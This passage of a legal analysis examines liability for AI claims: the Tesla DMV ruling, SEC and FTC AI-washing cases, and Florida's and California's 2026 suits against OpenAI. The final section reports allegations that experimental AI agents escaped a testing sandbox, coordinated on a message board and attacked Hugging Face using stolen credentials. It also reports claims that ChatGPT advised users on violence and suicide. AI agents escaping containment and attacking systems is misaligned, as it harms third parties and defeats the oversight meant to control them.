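The DMV also did not have to prove that Tesla meant to deceive anyone, because California's vehicle advertising law covers claims that a company should have known were misleading. If Musk sincerely believed that full autonomy was a few months away, that might defeat an investor's fraud claim, but it would not excuse the name of a product already on sale.

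The lower burden of proof comes with narrower remedies. Cox could recommend suspending Tesla's licenses for a month, but without proof of loss she would not order the company to pay buyers.

### What the finding is worth in a private suit

Unlike the *Benavides* jury, Cox explained which words were misleading and why. But the jury decided that Tesla was partly responsible for a particular death and injury, a question Cox did not decide.

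A plaintiff would most like to stop Tesla from disputing Cox's findings. California courts can prevent a company from rearguing an issue it lost before an agency if the agency acted much like a court and the company had a full opportunity to defend itself. The five-day hearing, with lawyers and expert witnesses, may well meet those conditions. However, the decision must also be final, and the issue must be the same in both cases. The decision is not final while Tesla's lawsuit is pending, so the company has a reason to fight a ruling it has already obeyed.

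The second requirement limits the decision's reach even if Tesla loses. Cox ruled on advertising that began in May 2021. A buyer who read the same website text in 2022 could make good use of her findings but would still have to prove his own reliance and loss. The family of someone who died in 2019 would have to argue that "Autopilot" meant the same thing to consumers then as it did in 2021. A plaintiff who sues over something Musk said in an interview would get even less help, because Cox's findings concerned different statements.

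Without that binding effect, a plaintiff can try to show the decision to a jury as evidence. The federal hearsay rules have an exception for factual findings from an official investigation, unless the circumstances suggest that they are untrustworthy. Judges disagree about how far this exception covers rulings by other judges. Tesla would also object under Rule 403 that jurors might defer to Cox instead of weighing the evidence themselves. That objection is serious because Cox answered a question similar to the one before the jury, but under a different legal standard.

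Plaintiffs may also want to tell the jury that Tesla stopped using the name "Autopilot" in California. Federal Rule 407 generally bars evidence of later safety measures as proof of fault, so that companies are not afraid to make improvements. Some courts do not apply the rule to changes that an authority forced on the company, and Tesla made this change under threat of suspension. The testimony and Tesla's own poll may be the most useful parts of the DMV case for future plaintiffs, who can seek this evidence themselves. A jury can consider it without accepting Cox's conclusions.

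## SEC and FTC cases over exaggerated AI claims

The California DMV could discipline Tesla because it licenses carmakers, but most companies that sell AI need no such license. When they exaggerate, the SEC and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) are the agencies most likely to act, the SEC on behalf of investors and the FTC on behalf of consumers and small businesses. Both have brought cases over AI washing since 2024, and most ended in settlements. The most important exception involves Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, who is fighting an SEC suit and a criminal prosecution.

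### What each agency must prove

The SEC can enforce Rule 10b-5, the antifraud rule that investors use, without proving reliance or loss. It can also sue under Section 17(a) of the Securities Act, which applies to people who offer or sell securities. As the charges in the SEC's *Complaint* (2025) against Saniger set out, one part of that section requires intent or recklessness, but negligence is enough for the other two. Those two parts cover obtaining money through an untrue statement of material fact and business practices that deceive the buyer. A chief executive who carelessly repeats an engineer's wrong figure while raising money could therefore lose to the SEC, even though carelessness alone would not support a private suit under Rule 10b-5.

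The SEC's marketing rule also bars investment advisers from stating a material fact in an advertisement unless they reasonably believe they can prove it if the SEC asks.

The FTC enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices." A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something that matters to their decisions. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive. A company must also have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it, a requirement called substantiation. For example, a company that advertises a test result must have done the test.

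The FTC's requirement that companies have evidence for their advertising claims makes a big difference when a company compares its AI with people. The investors who challenged GM's claim that its robotaxis were "safer than a human driver" failed partly because they had no figures on how people drive. Under the FTC's standard, GM would have needed such figures before it advertised the claim, and the agency could win by showing that GM had none. An executive's remark in an interview is harder to challenge, because the FTC would first have to show that the executive was promoting the product.

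The FTC has more trouble than the SEC getting money from defendants. In a case of simple deception, it normally has to win an order in its own administrative process and then sue again in federal court (DLA Piper, 2026). It has a more direct route when a company breaks one of its specific rules, such as those on telemarketing and the sale of business opportunities. This may partly explain why so many of its AI cases involve people who sell ways to get rich.

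### The SEC's settlements and Joonko

The SEC brought the first two cases in March 2024, against small investment advisers. According to Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test*, Delphia claimed to use AI to "predict which companies and trends are about to make it big," but the SEC found that it did not have the AI capabilities it advertised. Global Predictions called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor" and advertised "expert AI-driven forecasts." The SEC found these claims false and misleading too. Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000, and neither admitted nor denied the findings. The SEC also faulted both firms for lacking procedures to catch such statements.

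Presto Automation, a listed company, sold a voice system for taking orders at drive-through restaurants and said it eliminated the need for people to take orders. The SEC found that another company's technology had run the early units, and that when Presto introduced its own version, people had to help with most orders. Presto settled in January 2025, during what Gibson Dunn's *Securities Enforcement 2025 Mid-Year Update* (2025) called a "flurry" of SEC cases before the change of administration. The SEC ordered Presto to stop violating the law but imposed no fine.

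In June 2024, the SEC sued Ilit Raz, the founder and former chief executive of Joonko, a startup that said it used AI to help employers find diverse candidates. It was the first AI-washing case the agency filed without already having a settlement, according to Orrick's *AI Washing Enforcement Continues, Highlighting Risks to Companies and Investors* (2024). The SEC's enforcement director called it an "old school" fraud with new buzzwords. That description is fair because the alleged lies were largely about Joonko's customers and revenue, so even a verdict would resolve little about AI.

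Paul Roberts, the chief executive of Kubient, went to prison in a related case. Kubient sold software called KAI, which it said used AI to detect fake views of online advertisements. In documents for its public offering, Kubient said KAI had prevented about 300% more ad fraud than competing products, but the SEC alleged that the company had analyzed no actual data. Roberts pleaded guilty to criminal charges and was sentenced to a year and a day. A guilty plea is much stronger evidence than a settlement because the defendant admits the crime in court. But prosecutors described the crime as an accounting fraud scheme, so his plea is stronger evidence about Kubient's accounting than about KAI's abilities.

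### The founder of Nate

Saniger founded Nate in 2018. Its app was supposed to let people buy from any online store with one tap, while AI filled in the size, address and payment details. In a pitch document for its first investors, he described the app as "able to transact online without human intervention." The SEC alleges that contractors, mainly in the Philippines, placed the orders by hand.

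Saniger's most damaging statement may be his answer in February 2020 to an investor's employee, who had asked about the "failure rate today in terms of when a human needs to get involved." He replied that the success rate for "the automation piece only" was 93% to 97% for users who represented the entire world, and above 99% for the company's target customers. According to the SEC, people were completing virtually all orders at the time. The investor put in $4 million about five weeks later.

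Saniger's answer was full of conditions, which gives his lawyers a possible defense. The SEC has to argue that the answer "implied" that most purchases needed no human, and Saniger could say he was estimating how the automation would perform across a broad range of users. But the question was about human involvement "today." An investor who asks how often people step in, and is told the success rate is above 90%, will naturally conclude that people rarely step in.

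When Nate raised another $34 million in 2021, investors received a second pitch document, which said Nate's "neural networks" could "transact on websites in the same way consumers do." Saniger told one investor on May 19 that AI powered the app. On June 11, an employee confirmed in a message to him that the automation rate was "essentially zero."

That message is the kind of internal evidence that the *Lamontagne* investors lacked, but it came more than three weeks after the May 19 meeting, which limits its value as proof of what Saniger knew then. The SEC relies instead on the regular updates he got from his engineers, who it says had told him at various times that they had not yet built working AI. The message is more useful as evidence about the sale of shares that closed later in June, if he read it before that sale. Saniger sold $3 million of his own shares that month.

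The alleged deception also included staged demonstrations. According to the SEC, Saniger kept engineers on standby during demonstrations to complete test purchases by hand, and gave them a "VIP" list of potential investors whose later orders they should also process quickly. The SEC had treated a staged demonstration as fraud before. It alleged that Nikola, an electric truck maker, filmed a prototype that seemed to be driving but was rolling downhill. Nikola paid $125 million without admitting or denying the findings. According to the SEC, its founder, Trevor Milton, also made misleading claims in tweets and interviews. Prosecutors charged him too, but he received a presidential pardon in March 2025.

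Nate did begin to automate some purchases in the fall of 2021, using bots, which are simpler programs that work only on websites their makers have prepared them for. Saniger had earlier criticized competitors by telling investors that bots "crash every time the merchant adds a new product to the site". The SEC can use that statement to show that he knew the difference between bots and the AI he had promised.

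*Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, announced a parallel criminal case on the day the SEC sued. It charged Saniger with one count of securities fraud and one of wire fraud, each with a maximum of 20 years in prison. Prosecutors allege that he told employees to keep the automation rate secret, restricted access to the dashboard that displayed it, and called the figures a "trade secret." Even if a startup has honest reasons to hide its performance from competitors, they would not explain giving investors a false picture of it. CBS News' *Former nate CEO who used human workers instead of AI* reports that, according to the indictment, Nate set up a second call center in Romania when a tropical storm hit the Philippines in October 2021. This suggests how much the app still depended on people.

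Prosecutors acknowledge that Saniger bought AI technology from another company and hired data scientists to develop it. He could therefore argue that he was building a real product and expected it to work soon. That argument would be a good defense of a forecast, but a poor one for a statement about how the app was already completing purchases. A jury might still consider it when deciding whether he meant to cheat anyone.

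The two cases could end differently. Prosecutors must prove intent beyond a reasonable doubt, while the SEC needs to show only that its account is more likely true than not, and negligence would be enough for some of its charges. An acquittal would not end the SEC's suit, but a conviction would probably prevent Saniger from disputing the same facts in it.

Saniger has pleaded not guilty and is free on a $250,000 bond, according to Quinn Emanuel. He waived extradition from Spain, where he was living. His pretrial motions were due in September 2026, and the court scheduled a status conference for November 5. The SEC's suit moved more slowly because the agency had to serve him in Spain under an international treaty, and the judge set its first conference for June 2026. No court has yet tested the evidence in either case.

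Quinn Emanuel expects a verdict to give companies their first real example of how a disputed AI-disclosure case is resolved. The verdict would be most useful for cases where a company claims that software does work that people are secretly doing. A public boast about a working product would raise other questions, because Saniger made most of the statements in the SEC's complaint privately, to professional investors who had asked him for specifics.

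### The FTC's cases

DoNotPay, a subscription service for consumers with legal problems, advertised itself as "the world's first robot lawyer" and offered to draft "ironclad" demand letters and contracts. The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer and had not hired lawyers to check its work. Ferguson (2024), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, noted that DoNotPay's website also featured praise attributed to the Los Angeles Times that came from a high school student's article on a blog the newspaper hosted.

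In letters to people who commented on the settlement, the FTC distinguished unsubstantiated claims from false or misleading ones. It placed the comparison with a human lawyer in the first group. The second included the claim that the service could check a small business's website for legal violations using only the customer's email address. The agency did not have to show how much worse than a lawyer the software was, which would have been difficult and expensive to measure.

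In January 2025, the FTC commissioners approved a final order requiring DoNotPay to pay $193,000, tell its subscribers from 2021 to 2023 about the settlement, and stop claiming without evidence that its service performs like a real lawyer. The company neither admitted nor denied the allegations, according to the ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*.

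Evolv sells scanners that use AI to look for weapons, including at school entrances. In late 2024, the FTC alleged that the company had exaggerated how well the scanners detected weapons and ignored harmless items. According to Everything-PR, the resulting order bars unsupported claims about detection, false alarms, speed and labor costs, including comparisons with metal detectors. It also gave certain schools 60 days to cancel their contracts. Evolv did not admit the allegations.

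Workado's claim was the easiest to test because it was a number. The company said its software for detecting AI-written text was 98% accurate, but according to Benesch, a law firm, the FTC put the true figure at 53%, which is barely better than guessing. DiResta (2026), in *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation*, gives one likely reason for the gap. Workado said it had developed the tool with a wide range of material, such as blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but the FTC alleged that its developers had trained or adjusted the underlying model mainly to classify academic writing. Workado paid nothing, but it had to stop making unsupported claims and notify its customers.

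Air AI sold business coaching together with "conversational AI" that it said could replace human customer service representatives. In August 2025, the FTC sued the company and its three owners, alleging that some customers had lost as much as $250,000 after relying on promises of large earnings and guaranteed refunds. AI was part of the sales pitch, but the unsupported claims were mainly about what buyers would earn, and buyers denied refunds would have had the same complaint if the product had not involved AI.

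Air AI and its owners settled with the FTC in March 2026. The FTC announced an $18 million judgment but required them to pay only $50,000, suspending the rest because they could not pay the full amount. The proposed order also bans them from selling business opportunities.

### Why the FTC withdrew its order against Rytr

In December 2024, the FTC completed a settlement with Rytr, whose AI writing service could generate customer reviews. The order banned Rytr from offering a review-writing service. A year later, the FTC set the order aside after President Trump's administration had told it to reconsider orders that "unduly burden AI innovation". According to Mondaq, the FTC appears to have done this on its own initiative only once or twice before in two decades.

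In the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the commissioners concluded that the original complaint had never described a violation. The FTC recognized three main situations in which a company breaks the law by giving others the means to deceive: it supplies deceptive marketing material, its product is inherently deceptive, or it knows or should know that customers will use the product to deceive. The complaint showed none of these. It alleged that some users had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews, but not that anyone had published them. The commissioners also rejected the claim that the service was unfair. The complaint showed no likely injury, and its assertion that the service had little or no legitimate use conflicted with its own description of a tool that helps people write detailed reviews quickly.

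The commissioners' reasoning about the complaint is persuasive, but someone who generates thousands of detailed reviews is unlikely to have bought thousands of products. A more thorough investigation might have shown where those reviews went.

Rytr had not exaggerated what its software could do, so the reversal does not protect companies that make exaggerated claims. The commissioners wrote that people who deceive consumers about what their AI can do should still be held accountable, and cited DoNotPay as an example. Ferguson, who became chairman in 2025, had voted against the Rytr settlement and for the DoNotPay one on the same day in 2024. He saw the DoNotPay case as holding AI companies to the same standards of honesty as everyone else, not as regulating AI itself.

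Mondaq argues that the FTC has largely stopped acting against AI companies over what their products can do. The FTC's continued false advertising cases are consistent with this, because a company can be responsible for its own claims without being responsible for everything customers do with its product.

The agency's cases in 2026 fit this pattern. In January, it settled with Growth Cave, whose sales pitch included software that would supposedly automate most of a customer's work. In May, it acted against Cox Media Group and two smaller companies over an advertising service called "Active Listening." The companies allegedly said the service used AI to target ads based on conversations that people's devices had picked up. According to DiResta, the FTC found that the service used no voice data and consisted of reselling email lists at a large markup. Cox agreed to pay $880,000, and the other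 two $25,000 each. This is an unusual case of AI washing because the companies advertised surveillance that many people would have found alarming if it had been real.

On July 1, 2026, the FTC also proposed a policy statement on the accuracy of AI systems. Under the proposal, a chatbot's wrong answer would not in itself be deception, but a company could violate Section 5 if it misrepresented how often its system makes mistakes or secretly designed the system to pursue goals that users would not expect. A disclosure could prevent the deception only if it was clear and prominent enough to change what users expect. A line in the terms of service would not be enough. Even if finalized, the statement would explain how the agency reads the law but would not bind courts.

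The SEC has also narrowed its priorities but has not abandoned AI cases. Its enforcement director said in May 2026 that the agency was going "back to basics" and focusing on fraud in offerings, accounting and disclosure. False claims about AI fall within that focus. In April, federal prosecutors in Brooklyn indicted officers of a company that claimed to automate businesses with AI, though the charges concern the company's finances.

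### When executives are personally liable

The FTC can obtain an order against an executive who took part in a company's deception or had the authority to control it. To make him pay, it generally must also show that he knew of the deception, was recklessly indifferent to the truth, or suspected fraud and deliberately avoided finding out. The chief executive of a small company usually has the authority to control the deception, because he can approve or stop the company's advertising. To prove his state of mind, the FTC needs evidence such as complaints he read or test results he received.

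The SEC's main question is who made the statement. Under Rule 10b-5, that is the person with ultimate authority over its content, which is why the agency alleged that Saniger had "ultimate authority" over the second pitch document. Executives make the statements they speak themselves or post on their own accounts, and the SEC charged Musk personally over his "funding secured" tweet. An executive can also be liable for knowingly or recklessly helping someone else commit the fraud.

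The agencies charged executives in only some of the AI cases.

| Company | Whose words | Executive charged personally |
|---|---|---|
| Delphia | Company's marketing | No |
| Global Predictions | Company's marketing | No |
| Presto Automation | Company's filings and publicity | No |
| Joonko | Founder's claims to investors | Yes |
| Nate | Founder's claims and pitch documents | Yes, in civil and criminal cases |
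| DoNotPay | Company's marketing | No |
| Evolv | Company's marketing | No |
| Workado | Company's marketing | No |
| Air AI | Marketing by the company and its owners | Yes, all three owners |

The SEC's cases against individuals involve founders who allegedly personally lied to investors. The FTC has mostly charged the owners of alleged get-rich schemes. Besides its case against Air AI's owners, it obtained judgments of more than $20 million against the founders of Click Profit, according to Benesch. It also obtained a $15.7 million judgment, partly suspended, against FBA Machine and its owner, who had allegedly guaranteed income from online stores run with AI software.

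An executive can promote a product heavily and still avoid a personal charge. Joshua Browder, DoNotPay's chief executive, discussed the service on his own Twitter account, as Above the Law (2024) showed, but the FTC's *Complaint* names only the corporation. This doesn't mean the agency thought he was blameless, since it may have decided that an order against the company would protect consumers well enough, or dropped the idea of charging him in exchange for a quick settlement.

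Debevoise's *The SEC and DOJ Signal Continued Focus on AI Washing* (2025) describes the Saniger charges as a sign that the government would keep pursuing individuals, including those who raise money for private companies. But Saniger's alleged conduct is extreme, so the case offers little guidance on an executive who believes an optimistic staff report and repeats it in an interview.

### Consent orders as evidence

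Rule 408 would generally stop a plaintiff from using these settlements to prove liability. They would be weak evidence anyway, because when the SEC writes in a settled order that it "found" a statement misleading, it reached that finding itself, without a contested hearing like the one Judge Cox held in the DMV's case against Tesla.

Citing a consent order as evidence of wrongdoing is risky because the FTC may later reject the complaint behind it. Anyone who cited Rytr's order this way in early 2025 would have been relying on a complaint that the FTC, under different commissioners, later found inadequate on the same facts.

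Consent orders can still help plaintiffs indirectly. The agency's complaint may identify test results, former employees or internal messages that plaintiffs can then seek. An order also puts the company on notice that it needs evidence for its claims. If DoNotPay's chief executive now said in an advertisement that the service was as good as a lawyer, the company could not plausibly claim ignorance of that requirement, and the FTC could seek penalties for breaking the order.

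The settlements offer less guidance on claims by large AI companies. Many of the companies that settled were small, and some could not pay what they owed, let alone fund years of litigation as Tesla did against the DMV, so they had good reason to settle even if they had a plausible defense. The SEC's cases also mostly concerned whether a company was using the AI it described, which is easier to establish than how well a real system works. The FTC did challenge claims about how well AI worked in its cases against DoNotPay, Evolv and Workado, but all three settled, so no judge decided how much testing a company needs before it says its AI performs as well as a person.

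## State lawsuits over OpenAI's safety claims

Most of the companies that settled AI cases with the SEC and the FTC were small. In 2026, two states sued one of the largest AI companies, OpenAI, and accused it of misleading the public about safety. Florida sued in June over harm to ChatGPT users and named OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant. California sued in November over experimental AI models that had escaped OpenAI's control during testing, but did not sue Altman. The complaints are only allegations, but they show how government lawyers intend to use public statements by an AI company and its chief executive.

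### Florida's ten counts

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued Altman and five OpenAI companies on June 1, 2026, in a state court in Highlands County. He alleges that ChatGPT has advised people on violence and suicide, made teenagers dependent on it and collected children's data without their parents' consent. His examples include the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose death is the subject of a separate suit, and a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Phoenix Ikner, the accused gunman, allegedly asked ChatGPT about his gun minutes before the shooting. In April 2026, Uthmeier had opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI over the shooting, according to the ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*.

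Every count except the ninth names Altman as well as the company.

| Count | Claim | What public statements could help prove |
|---:|---|---|
| 1 | Unfair and immoral practices | OpenAI claimed safety and reliability that ChatGPT lacked |
| 2 | Unconscionable practices | Users accepted fixed terms after misleading safety claims |
| 3 | Deceptive practices | Claims about safety, ability and testing were misleading |
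| 4 | Unfair collection of children's data | Very little |
| 5 | Negligence | The defendants could foresee the danger |
| 6 | Gross negligence | They consciously disregarded it |
| 7 | Defective design | What consumers expected, and what the defendants knew |
| 8 | Failure to warn | They knew of dangers they did not disclose |
| 9 | Fraud (OpenAI only) | OpenAI falsely told families that ChatGPT was safe for teenagers |
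| 10 | Public nuisance | The same points as in the other nine counts |

The first four counts rely on the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act. Its test of deception is much like the FTC's, so the state does not have to identify a Floridian who heard a particular interview. The state can collect up to $10,000 for each willful violation, and a violation is willful if the defendant knew or should have known that the conduct was deceptive.

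Fraud is harder to prove because it requires reliance. Uthmeier asserts that Florida consumers relied on OpenAI's safety claims but does not name one who did. He also alleges that OpenAI knew "or should have known" that ChatGPT was unsafe for teenagers, but if OpenAI only should have known, it was careless, which falls short of fraud. The main statement in this count is OpenAI's line "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default." OpenAI could argue that it promised very little by saying "helps." But a parent could reasonably take the line to mean that the default settings protect a child, and the state can test whether they do.

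Uthmeier also wants court orders, damages and punitive damages. In three counts he only reserves the right to seek punitive damages, presumably because a Florida plaintiff needs the judge's permission first, as Jeremy Banner's widow did in her suit against Tesla. He still includes punitive damages in his closing list of requests.

In response, OpenAI spokesperson Kayla Wood said minors "need significant protection" and listed a more protective version of ChatGPT for them, an age-prediction tool, and parental controls, according to NPR's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses*. Uthmeier says the free version of ChatGPT has no age check, and that the parental controls do nothing unless the family links its accounts. Both descriptions could be partly right, since a tool that guesses someone's age does not verify it. Data on how often the tool mistakes a child for an adult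 would help settle the disagreement. Wood's statement does not address the allegations about adults, who make up many of Uthmeier's examples.

### The case for holding Altman liable

A chief executive is not automatically liable for everything his company does. Uthmeier will probably have to show that Altman took part in the deception or had the authority to control it, because Florida courts look to federal decisions on the FTC Act when they apply the state's consumer law. The negligence counts require evidence that Altman himself acted carelessly.

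Florida Attorney General Uthmeier alleges that Altman directed ChatGPT's design and safety policies and personally chose which features went into production. He also accuses Altman and OpenAI of disregarding repeated warnings from experts inside and outside the company.

The most specific allegation concerns GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024. Uthmeier says the company moved up the launch to beat a Google release by a day and cut months of safety testing to a week. He alleges that Altman personally overruled safety staff who asked for more time. If internal messages or testimony confirm this, it would be much better evidence of gross negligence than anything Altman said in an interview, because it would show that he made a decision about this product just after hearing the objections.

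The allegation has gaps. The only source Uthmeier cites at that point in the complaint is a news article quoting an unnamed employee. He would also have to show that longer testing would have revealed the problem and that OpenAI would have fixed it. His list of people harmed while using GPT-4o includes Raine but not Ikner, so he has not yet tied the rushed launch to the Florida State shooting, the complaint's most prominent Florida case.

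Uthmeier also accuses Altman of misleading colleagues about safety reviews. In December 2022, Altman allegedly assured OpenAI's board that a safety panel had approved features of the upcoming GPT-4, and the board then learned that the panel had not approved some of them. In 2023, he allegedly told OpenAI's president that, according to the company's lawyers, a new model did not need a safety review. The general counsel replied that he was "confused where sam got that impression." The state can use these statements as evidence that Altman knew which reviews the company had skipped, but not as examples of deceiving consumers, because consumers never heard them.

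Much of this material comes from an April 2026 article in *The New Yorker*, for which the reporters interviewed more than a hundred people. The article is hearsay if the state offers it to prove what happened in those meetings, so Uthmeier will need the participants' testimony or documents. His complaint therefore alleges the defendants' public statements from "personal knowledge" and everything else "upon information and belief," the phrase lawyers use for claims they believe but cannot vouch for.

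Some of the insiders' remarks would be easier to use. Jan Leike, who led an OpenAI safety team, emailed the board that the company was putting products and revenue first and safety third. He was an employee writing about his own job, so the state could offer the email against OpenAI as proof of what it said. When he left the company, Leike also wrote on X that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products," but OpenAI could object that he no longer spoke as an employee.

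Altman may first argue that Florida courts lack jurisdiction over him. He lives in California, and Florida's corporate shield doctrine generally protects out-of-state executives from being sued in Florida over work they did elsewhere for their companies. The doctrine has an exception for fraud and other intentional misconduct. Uthmeier alleges willful conduct but did not name Altman in the fraud count, which makes the exception harder to invoke.

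That omission is probably due to the fact that Altman never specifically claims, in the remarks Uthmeier quotes, that ChatGPT is safe for teenagers. The fraud count uses a line from the company's marketing instead.

### Altman's public statements

The complaint draws on remarks Altman made about AI from 2015 to 2025. Uthmeier's lawyers incorporated all 171 factual paragraphs into every count, so they rarely say which remark supports which claim. The pairings below are based on what each claim requires.

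| Altman's statement | Kind | Counts it best supports | Likely objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 is a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket" (2025) | Boast | 3, 7 | Puffery |
| AI will bring "astounding triumphs" such as fixing the climate (2024) | Boast | 3 | Forecast, opinion |
| A safety team will get 20% of OpenAI's computing power | Safety promise | 3, 6 | Promise about the future; no reliance by users |
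| OpenAI learns to build safe systems by releasing them "while the stakes are relatively low" (2025) | Safety claim | 3, 6 | Opinion |
| Superhuman AI could wipe people out without being evil (2015) | Admission of risk | 6, 7 | Not about ChatGPT |
| AI will "probably most likely lead to the end of the world" (2015) | Admission of risk | 6, 7 | Joke, opinion |
| AI could design pathogens or hack computers (2023) | Admission of risk | 6, 8 | Different danger |
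| He has guns, gold and gas masks in case AI attacks | Admission of risk | 6 | Unfair prejudice |

OpenAI would call the GPT-5 line puffery, since nobody would take the comparison of a chatbot to a team of scientists literally. But "Ph.D. level" suggests a standard, and the FTC treated DoNotPay's comparison of its software to a human lawyer as a claim that needed evidence. OpenAI's scores on graduate-level exams might show that the claim was true, but citing them would concede that it is measurable.

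Uthmeier's evidence does not fit Altman's boast well. He cites a study that found errors in about 45% of answers to questions about the news, but it covered several chatbots, and he does not connect it to GPT-5. The boast also came too late to influence what Raine or his parents expected, because Altman made it in August 2025, four months after Raine died.

The design count uses the consumer expectations test, under which the *Benavides* jury heard Musk's praise of Autopilot. Musk's claims mattered there because people could reasonably disagree about whether a car like McGee's should stop for a parked vehicle. Hardly anyone would expect a chatbot to help a teenager plan his suicide, whether or not they had heard Altman's boast about experts. Altman's praise therefore adds less to Florida's case than Musk's did to the crash victims'.

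His prediction of "astounding triumphs" came from a 2024 blog post about the coming decades. It is plainly a forecast, and no reasonable user would choose ChatGPT because its maker expects AI to help establish a space colony. The complaint also quotes, without naming a speaker, a forecast from a 2019 Microsoft announcement that human-level AI would be the most important technology in history.

Altman's remark about low stakes came from a TED conversation in April 2025. Uthmeier points out that Raine died the same day and says, in his own words, that Altman was proposing to release systems "rather than using safety guardrails." In the quotation, Altman says that people have to care about safety throughout AI's development and that OpenAI learns to make systems safe by releasing them. The quotation omits words in two places, and OpenAI could ask the court to let the jury hear them. It could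 also object that the matching dates would inflame jurors without proving anything about what Altman knew.

Even so, the remark is useful to the state because it describes a deliberate policy of learning from the public's use of a product and shows that Altman thought the stakes were low at the time. A jury could find that belief unreasonable if the state produced reports of users in crisis that OpenAI already had.

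Uthmeier also cites statements that bear on Altman's honesty. He disputes Altman's claim about how many people used the app made by Altman's first company, says Altman wrongly called himself chairman of the startup incubator Y Combinator in SEC filings, and quotes Altman's testimony that he is "an honest and trustworthy business person." Courts generally do not let a party prove that someone lied on one occasion by showing that he lied on others. But if Altman testifies, the state's lawyers could probably ask about some of these incidents to challenge his credibility.

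### The superalignment promise

OpenAI set up its superalignment team to work out how people could keep control of AI much smarter than they are. Uthmeier alleges that Altman pledged the team 20% of the company's computing power but that it received only 1% to 2%. According to a researcher on the team, most of that was "on the oldest cluster with the worst chips." OpenAI later dissolved the team.

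This is the easiest statement in the complaint to check because it contains a number, but the check depends on what the percentages are shares of. Uthmeier dates the pledge to 2022 and describes it as a share of OpenAI's computing power. When OpenAI announced the team in July 2023, it promised 20% of the computing power it had secured up to then, spread over four years. If the 1% to 2% is a share of a later, larger total, the two figures are not directly comparable. For example, 2% of a total that had grown tenfold would equal 20% of the original. The team lasted less than a year, so growth is unlikely to explain the whole gap, but the state will need OpenAI's records to establish the size of the shortfall.

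OpenAI could also say that it had four years to deliver, but that argument is weak because the company dissolved the team in the first year.

Even a clearly broken promise may not be deception, because the law generally treats a promise as a lie only if the speaker never intended to keep it. Records showing that OpenAI never budgeted for the 20% would help the state more than records showing that it cut the team's share later. Uthmeier must also explain how the pledge misled consumers. Few people choose a chatbot by how its maker allocates computing power, though the pledge may well have influenced researchers deciding where to work or officials deciding whether to regulate.

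The pledge fits the gross negligence count better, since it suggests that OpenAI recognized a serious danger, decided how much effort it deserved, and then did much less. But the team was studying how to control future AI systems, so Uthmeier would have to persuade a jury that neglect of that problem is evidence of how carefully OpenAI tested a chatbot that teenagers were already using.

### Warnings as proof of knowledge

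In the design count, Uthmeier alleges that Altman and OpenAI knew ChatGPT could cause harm, "including—according to them—the extinction of humanity," and released it anyway. He wants a jury to take Altman's warnings as true, which the rule on an opposing party's statements allows.

However, the warnings show that executives knew some future AI might escape human control, not that they foresaw a chatbot encouraging a suicidal teenager. Most of the warnings are also much older than the product. Altman said in 2015 that AI would probably end the world but that "there'll be great companies" in the meantime, and Uthmeier calls this cavalier. The web page Uthmeier cites is titled "Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'," which suggests that Altman was taking the danger more seriously than the joke implies.

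OpenAI could even use the warnings in its defense, because its chief executive's talk of extinction is evidence that the company did not present AI as harmless. The state could answer that warnings about extinction don't inform parents about what ChatGPT might say to a child.

OpenAI's documents are more useful to Uthmeier than Altman's interviews. OpenAI wrote in its 2023 technical report on GPT-4 that the model might produce undesirable content "such as giving advice on committing crimes." That is close to what allegedly happened before the Florida State shooting. OpenAI can reply that it disclosed the risk, but a warning has to reach the people it is meant to protect, and few ChatGPT users read technical reports.

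### California and the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a sandbox, a testing environment meant to isolate them, and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that they used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (Headwaters Wire, 2026), an AI-assisted summary of the state's allegations, reports that about 1,200 agents used a message board and about 700 went on to attack. The attack lasted about two and a half days.

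State officials responded quickly. A coalition of 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. In August, Alabama issued a subpoena in an inquiry that names Altman, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, began a formal investigation the same month and served a subpoena at the end of September, as he announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

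California Attorney General Bonta's office had already negotiated with OpenAI over its corporate restructuring. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), he said he had secured concessions to ensure that "safety will be prioritized."

California Attorney General Bonta sued in San Francisco on November 16, 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, its main for-profit company, and "Does 1-100," placeholders for people or companies the state may identify later. It does not name Altman as a defendant, but California's rules on placeholders could let Bonta add an executive if he learns new facts about that person's role.

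### The assurances and the incidents

Bonta's deception theory combines two kinds of statement. He alleges that OpenAI warned the public for nearly a decade that AI could carry out cyberattacks, but also repeatedly assured the public that it had the danger under control because it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure sandboxes. The two together help the state more than either would alone, because the warnings show that OpenAI understood the risk and the assurances gave people a reason not to worry about it.

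In the introduction to his complaint, Bonta attributes the assurances to OpenAI rather than to any named executive. One source of these assurances is the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's published policy for managing severe risks from its models. According to Headwaters Wire, Bonta alleges that the company never put in place the continuous monitoring the policy called for.

Against these assurances he sets a series of incidents inside OpenAI:

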